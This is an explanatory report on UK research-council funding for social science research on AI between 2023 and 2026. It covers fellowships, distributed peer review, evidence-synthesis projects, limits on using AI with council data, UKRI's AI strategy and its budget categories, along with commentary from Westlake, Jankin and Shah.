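In the post, Westlake rejected, for the present, some people's argument that a really good researcher would consider every perspective and so make pluralism unnecessary. His reason was that people have to choose which questions to ask and which methods to master. He wondered whether the argument might hold in a world of super-intelligent AI, or of researchers assisted by AI. But AI could also make groupthink worse if thousands of researchers took their ideas from the same few models.

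In the Works in Progress interview, Westlake also applied the economics of his books to the question of whether AI companies should pay to train their models on creative work. Strong copyright protects writers and musicians from people who copy them, and without any protection they would produce less. But intangible assets are more valuable in combination, and strong rights make them harder to combine. Westlake thought that if the creative industries alone set the terms, companies would either be unable to train on their work or have to pay an exorbitant price. He favoured new institutions to settle these disputes, such as exchanges for trading copyright, but doubted that modern governments are good at creating them.

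Westlake was less certain about energy. A service economy can usually manage with expensive electricity because it can import energy-intensive goods. He said AI might be an exception if countries gain a great deal from running large data centres at home.

The council's own position is broader. On UKRI's *Artificial intelligence in the economy and society*, it says it supports research on how AI affects people, on how social science can guide AI's development, adoption and diffusion, and on the use of AI in social science itself. The last matches Westlake's dynamic rigour. By including AI's development, the council goes beyond its 2022 sentence about adoption and moves back towards its 2019 plan.

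### Designing AI and earning consent

Slava Jankin, who directs the Centre for AI in Government at Birmingham, wants social scientists to go further and help build AI systems. At a 2025 symposium that the council helped to organise, he argued that researchers who only criticise finished products leave the design to people with technical and commercial aims, according to the University of Birmingham's *The social science agenda for the AI revolution*.

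One contribution he proposed is causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from correlations. For example, a model trained on employment records might find that people who receive job coaching stay out of work for longer. But advisers may be sending the hardest cases to coaching, so a government that trusted the correlation might close a scheme that works. Another contribution is ethnography, the close observation of people's daily lives, which can reveal false assumptions about users before engineers build them into a product. Jankin also favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

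The university's article says such methods are already making AI "fundamentally better and safer", but it names no system they have improved and ends by advertising degree courses. The argument about causation is still sound. Jankin's programme would also require developers to involve social scientists early, and a public funder can pay for researchers more easily than it can get them onto a company's design team.

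Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, focuses more on public trust. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, a guest article in UKRI's newsletter, Shah (2026) argued that a technology needs a "social licence", meaning broad public acceptance, and that British consumers withheld it from genetically modified food in the 1990s. He cited a King's College London survey in which 41% of the public were afraid of AI and only 7% thought people would share its economic benefits fairly. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he said that developers and governments have to make AI trustworthy, through good governance and clear rules on who is liable for harm, rather than just urge people to trust it.

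Shah also holds that the hardest problems of AI now concern deployment, institutions and legitimacy more than capability. This is close to Westlake's view that new technology brings benefits only alongside other changes. Westlake's main examples are planning and finance, while Shah stresses skills, workflows and public consent. Shah wants funders of AI to reserve a share of their money for human questions, which would benefit the disciplines his academy represents. His prediction of failure may also be too strong, since more than half of the firms in the British Chambers of Commerce survey were using AI by March 2026 despite public fear.

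Consent matters more when the state uses people's records. Shah's example is Care.data, a plan to link patients' records from family doctors with hospital data. It collapsed because its organisers thought the benefits were too obvious to need public discussion. Westlake, who wants many more government datasets linked, told Works in Progress that the main difficulty is persuading cautious officials that they and their ministers will not get into trouble. Their caution is understandable after Care.data, and reassuring them will not be enough if the public objects.

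## Funding for research on AI, 2023 to 2026

The council previously saw the role of social science as guiding the adoption of new technologies. By May 2026, when UKRI last updated the council's statement on AI, the council had widened that role to guiding "the development and adoption of AI". It had also removed online bullying from its list of harms and added bias in decision-making.

The council still relies heavily on centres it chose before the release of ChatGPT, such as Digit and the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, for research on how AI affects people. Its main AI calls since 2023 have mostly dealt with how researchers can use AI and how it is changing their work. None aimed mainly to involve social scientists in designing AI systems for the public.

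### Fellowships on AI and science

In 2025 the UK Metascience Unit invited early-career philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers to study how AI is affecting science. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2025) lists the ESRC as the lead council, with the other six research councils and the science department as partners.

The unit used the call to test distributed peer review, in which applicants judge one another's proposals. Applicants might mark down their rivals, but UKRI said in the call that an algorithm would assign proposals so that reviewers' scores could not affect the ranking of their own applications. Each applicant had up to ten proposals to review, and anyone who missed the review deadline would automatically lose their chance of funding. Applicants could use generative AI, with caution, to write a proposal but not to review one. UKRI kept the final decision,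 partly so that it could fund a range of disciplines.

UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science* names 29 winners, each with up to £250,000 for up to two years. UKRI funds the 18 in Britain, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds six in the United States, and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funds five. The £4 million UKRI gives as the programme's value probably covers only the fellows in Britain, since 29 fellowships at the maximum would cost £7.25 million. The call capped each fellowship's full economic cost at £260,000, of which UKRI pays 80%, so 18 would cost it at most £3.7 million.

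A fellow at Manchester is studying how biomedical scientists at different career stages use AI, and whether it affects their productivity, their creativity and the variety of their research. Other projects examine the ethics of publishing AI outputs that researchers may not fully understand, and the use of AI to help researchers with learning disabilities. One at Reading concerns AI in agriculture and food science. UKRI says the project will look at how AI can support farmers, even though the call discouraged work on AI in other industries.

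The selection method may matter as much as the projects. In its five-year strategy, UKRI (2026) reports that the 2025 pilot of distributed peer review cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65%, and says it is extending the method across the councils. Speed is valuable in research on AI because a company may replace the model that a team proposes to study before the team gets a decision. The median decision on a responsive-mode proposal took 195 days in 2025-26. UKRI also says that applicants receive better and more consistent feedback, but it gives figures only for speed. Under this method applicants review one another's proposals, and in a small new field they may share the same assumptions. Westlake's worry about groupthink would then apply to both the proposals and the reviews.

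The Metascience Unit also funds research on using AI in funding decisions. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, a team there has £106,078 to test language models in four roles: filtering out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining reviewers' opinions and scoring separate criteria such as originality. UKRI has given the team access to successful and unsuccessful applications, so the researchers can compare the models' results with real decisions. This comparison is a good test of whether a model agrees with human panels, but a model that reproduced the panels' mistakes would also score well.

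### AI as a tool for social science

The largest of the new awards, £11.5 million over five years from October 2025, is for evidence synthesis, which combines the findings of all the relevant studies on a question. If a minister asks whether tutoring helps poorer pupils catch up, reviewers may have to screen thousands of papers to find a few dozen relevant ones. UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence* describes the funded project, METIUS, which will combine AI with human expertise to do this work faster and more cheaply. The ESRC and the Natural Environment Research Council fund it, with a contribution from the science department.

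Queen's University Belfast leads the consortium, whose members include University College London and the Campbell Collaboration. UKRI calls it the "successful consortium", which implies a competition, but does not explain in its announcement how it chose the winner. The team will produce example syntheses on education, crime and justice, climate and international development. The ESRC has also announced a £6 million fund for joint work with other research funders, including a project with the Jacobs Foundation on what works in classrooms.

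UKRI justifies METIUS by arguing that much useful research never reaches the people who make decisions. It cites an analysis, commissioned by the ESRC and the Government Office for Science, which found that UKRI's investments could address 81% of the priority evidence gaps identified by departments. If that is right, finding and summarising existing research may sometimes be more useful than funding new studies. But research that "could address" a gap may not settle the question. Working quickly also brings a risk that a fluent summary will leave out an important study, which a minister would find harder to notice than a missing review.

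In April 2024 the council took a cheaper approach, issuing a highlight notice for "AI for social science" in responsive mode. A highlight notice is a statement within an open competition that proposals on a named subject are especially welcome. According to UKRI's *ESRC responsive mode*, the council wanted researchers to apply AI tools to real social or economic problems, for example by analysing the data people leave online or modelling a complex economy. Grants had a full economic cost of £350,000 to £1 million.

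The notice had no dedicated funding. Reviewers judged proposals that responded to it alongside all the others and by the same criteria, so the council could use it to influence what people proposed but not which proposals were funded. Because applicants did not have to say that they were responding to the notice, the council has no simple way to count the grants that resulted.

### AI and the council's data

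In May 2026 the council was also reviewing how its surveys and data services use AI, including the tools they have adopted, and how AI could improve data collection and access. The review covers surveys, linked government records and smart data. Its effect on funding is not yet known.

In a post for the UK Data Service, Alison Park, now the council's deputy executive chair, wrote about expecting AI to help services with some of their processes and to help researchers find, understand and analyse datasets. But Park said that legal, ethical and technical problems limit its use with social science data. For instance, a researcher who used a language model on a company's servers to search thousands of survey answers about health would have to send confidential answers outside the secure system that protects them.

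A small call in 2026 shows how tight these limits are. Only people who had taken part in the council's two-day workshop in Manchester in June could lead a bid. UKRI expected to fund about four projects with a combined full economic cost of up to £875,000, and set a deadline of 14 October. Applicants had to show where AI would add to conventional analysis. They could use the council's surveys and smart data, but UKRI said that only synthetic versions of the linked government records were feasible. These are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real data. Researchers can test a method on them, but would still need the real records to confirm their findings. The linked records that Westlake values highly are therefore among the hardest for researchers to analyse with AI.

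### AI safety

None of these calls asked for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals that their developers did not intend. In the fellowship call, UKRI sought researchers interested in AI's effect on science and excluded general questions of ethics, safety and society, which it said were "covered much more substantially elsewhere". It did list "explainability and alignment in scientific AI" as a possible topic. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend, so a fellow could study whether a system that designs experiments does what its users want.

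Some AI research funded outside the ESRC would suit social scientists. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* sought research on AI's risks to people and society that looked beyond the capabilities of the models. The institute, a government body, named the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK as its partners, but not the ESRC. The ESRC does list among its activities Responsible AI UK, a cross-UKRI programme that aims to make AI safe and trustworthy. One of the programme's projects is about public voices in AI.

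### How social scientists already use AI

Most of the AI-related social science research funded by UKRI has probably come through routes other than the council's AI calls, including responsive mode and the other councils. *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,287 such projects, while the fellowships, METIUS and the data call will together support about two dozen in Britain.

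The ESRC funds the researchers' work for the Innovation Research Caucus. They found that machine learning is the dominant method. Established statistical and computational methods remain important, while the use of language processing, deep learning and, more recently, generative AI is growing quickly. The total of 3,287 projects depends on how broadly one defines AI. Given the range of methods, many of these projects may use AI as a tool for studying something else.

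Chen and colleagues also found that concerns about privacy, governance, transparency, trust and fairness have become more visible but remain uneven across projects. Some unevenness is reasonable, since a team that classifies old newspapers has less reason to worry about privacy than one that analyses patients' messages. Gaps would be more serious in projects that handle personal data. The researchers propose that UKRI assess responsible use throughout a project against six principles, including anticipating harm, involving the people affected and responding to what they say.

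### One AI programme for all the councils

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026 and put Charlotte Deane, head of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, in charge of the programme. In the announcement, UKRI committed £1.6 billion over four years to the AI sector, its largest single area of investment, and said further spending on AI would come from the rest of its budget. By July it was describing "more than £1.6 billion" as its total investment in AI, including curiosity-driven research and other programmes. The two descriptions conflict. If the later one is right, there may be little or no AI funding beyond the £1.6 billion.

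The strategy's £1.6 billion is about £400 million a year, roughly twice the ESRC's average annual budget under its 2022 to 2025 plan. METIUS, the fellowships and the data call come to about £16 million, or 1% of the total, though this comparison is rough because other bodies share the cost and the periods differ. A single upgrade to a Cambridge supercomputer, which UKRI lists under the strategy, costs £36 million, more than twice as much.

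UKRI intends to invest heavily in mathematics, computer science and engineering. Its strategic framework does not name the social sciences or reserve money for them, although Shah wanted funders to do so. Several of UKRI's commitments nevertheless need social science. It will fund research on how businesses adopt AI, study how AI is changing research, and support "social measures for effective and responsible deployment". It also plans to identify the complementary investments that organisations need before AI becomes useful to them. This is close to Westlake's argument about intangible assets. Deane's foreword mentions alignment and malicious use, but the framework lists safety under technical research. Most of the framework's social questions concern deployment, whereas the council's statement also covers development.

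### The end of the council's own plan

The ESRC appears to have had no delivery plan of its own since 2025, and UKRI's single annual plan now covers all nine councils. For 2026 to 2027, UKRI prefers "single, integrated UKRI programmes" to several programmes run by different councils. Each new programme has one senior leader, a team drawn from across the councils, and a board that includes government partners and independent experts. In 2019 the ESRC could make "Living with technology" a priority itself, but it now has to persuade the AI programme's leaders to pay for large projects of that kind or fund them from its remaining schemes.

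UKRI divides its budget into four categories, known as buckets. Three come from the government's classification of research spending, and UKRI added the fourth for the foundations of the research system.

| Bucket | Budget, 2026 to 2027 | Work relevant to social science |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £3.65 billion | Five new ESRC schemes for researchers' own ideas |
| Government and societal priorities | £1.92 billion | Research on knife crime, violence against women and girls, and children's learning at home |
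| Innovative companies | £1.64 billion | A share of the programmes on AI in professional and financial services |
| Foundations of the research system | £2.00 billion | Doctoral training and data resources, shared with other disciplines |

UKRI does not set a separate sum for social science under any of these headings. The ESRC's role in the plan is clearest in curiosity-driven research, where it is replacing its older grant schemes.

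### React, Connect and the larger schemes

The ESRC launched two pilots in April 2026, each with £1.5 million. One of them, React, funds urgent research that policymakers or front-line staff need. According to UKRI's *ESRC React Awards (pilot)* (2026), projects cost £50,000 to £100,000, and applicants must have a public-sector partner able to act on the results within six months. Under the ordinary process, the median decision alone took longer than that. A local council that had just given its social workers an AI note-taking tool, for example, could help researchers check the notes for errors before it extended the scheme.

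Connect funds new collaborations on risky or unfamiliar ideas. UKRI's *ESRC Connect Awards (pilot)* offers £50,000 to £150,000 for up to six months, and applicants again review one another. Researchers must explain how they will test whether an idea is viable, and the council accepts a negative finding as a valid result. Neither scheme is specifically for AI, and each has £1.5 million, so they can support a few dozen projects at most.

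The other three schemes are larger. According to the University of Worcester's *New ESRC funding schemes*, Grow offers up to £500,000 for career development, Explore offers up to £2 million for ambitious research by individuals or small teams, and Challenge will offer £2 million to £10 million for large collaborations from early 2027. The council opened two new schemes on 5 November 2026, according to ADR UK's *Latest news & blogs* (2026), and these were evidently Grow and Explore. It had planned to keep the old research grants open only until then, so the highlight notice on AI may have ended with them.

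In UKRI's *Economic and Social Research Council virtual town hall*, the council promised faster funding and more support for risky research, but also "more strategic management and curation" of the projects that researchers propose. Curation could correct gaps, for instance if every AI proposal concerned chatbots and none concerned welfare decisions, but it could also weaken researchers' freedom to choose their topics, which distinguishes responsive mode from a directed call.

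### Social scientists' concerns

Ed Bridges, head of policy at the Academy of Social Sciences, reported in March 2026 that the buckets had raised doubts about the future of curiosity-driven research. In *Policy update*, Bridges (2026) was also concerned about quality-related funding, the block grant that English universities can spend on research as they choose. He warned that spreading it across the buckets could be damaging, because universities might lose some of that freedom. He welcomed React and Connect.

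UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, had replied to the wider criticism in an open letter. He said that curiosity-driven research was protected and would "remain stable" until 2030, but that hard decisions would mean "negative outcomes for some". UKRI partly answered the question about block grants in later documents, which place quality-related funding in the curiosity-driven bucket. It promised to maintain the core of that funding in real terms.

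UKRI's commitment to funding researchers' own proposals is weaker. It plans to spend £815 million on them in 2026 to 2027 and £3.3 billion over four years, which leaves an average of about £828 million for each of the later years. With inflation at 2%, that would be a small real-terms cut. UKRI also says that about half its budget supports curiosity-driven research, but that figure includes a proportionate share of the spending on foundations. The curiosity-driven bucket alone is 40% of the budget.

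In September, Chapman (2026) acknowledged in *One year of leading UKRI* that some people were feeling negative effects, but argued that short-term adjustments were necessary for a more effective system. He said that UKRI would be "deliberate and selective" and did not expect everyone to agree with its choices. Those choices will matter a great deal to social scientists who study AI. Across the new programmes, UKRI wants an average of at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money. A company may well help pay for research on how its customers adopt AI, but it has little reason to fund a study of how automated decisions affect people who claim benefits.
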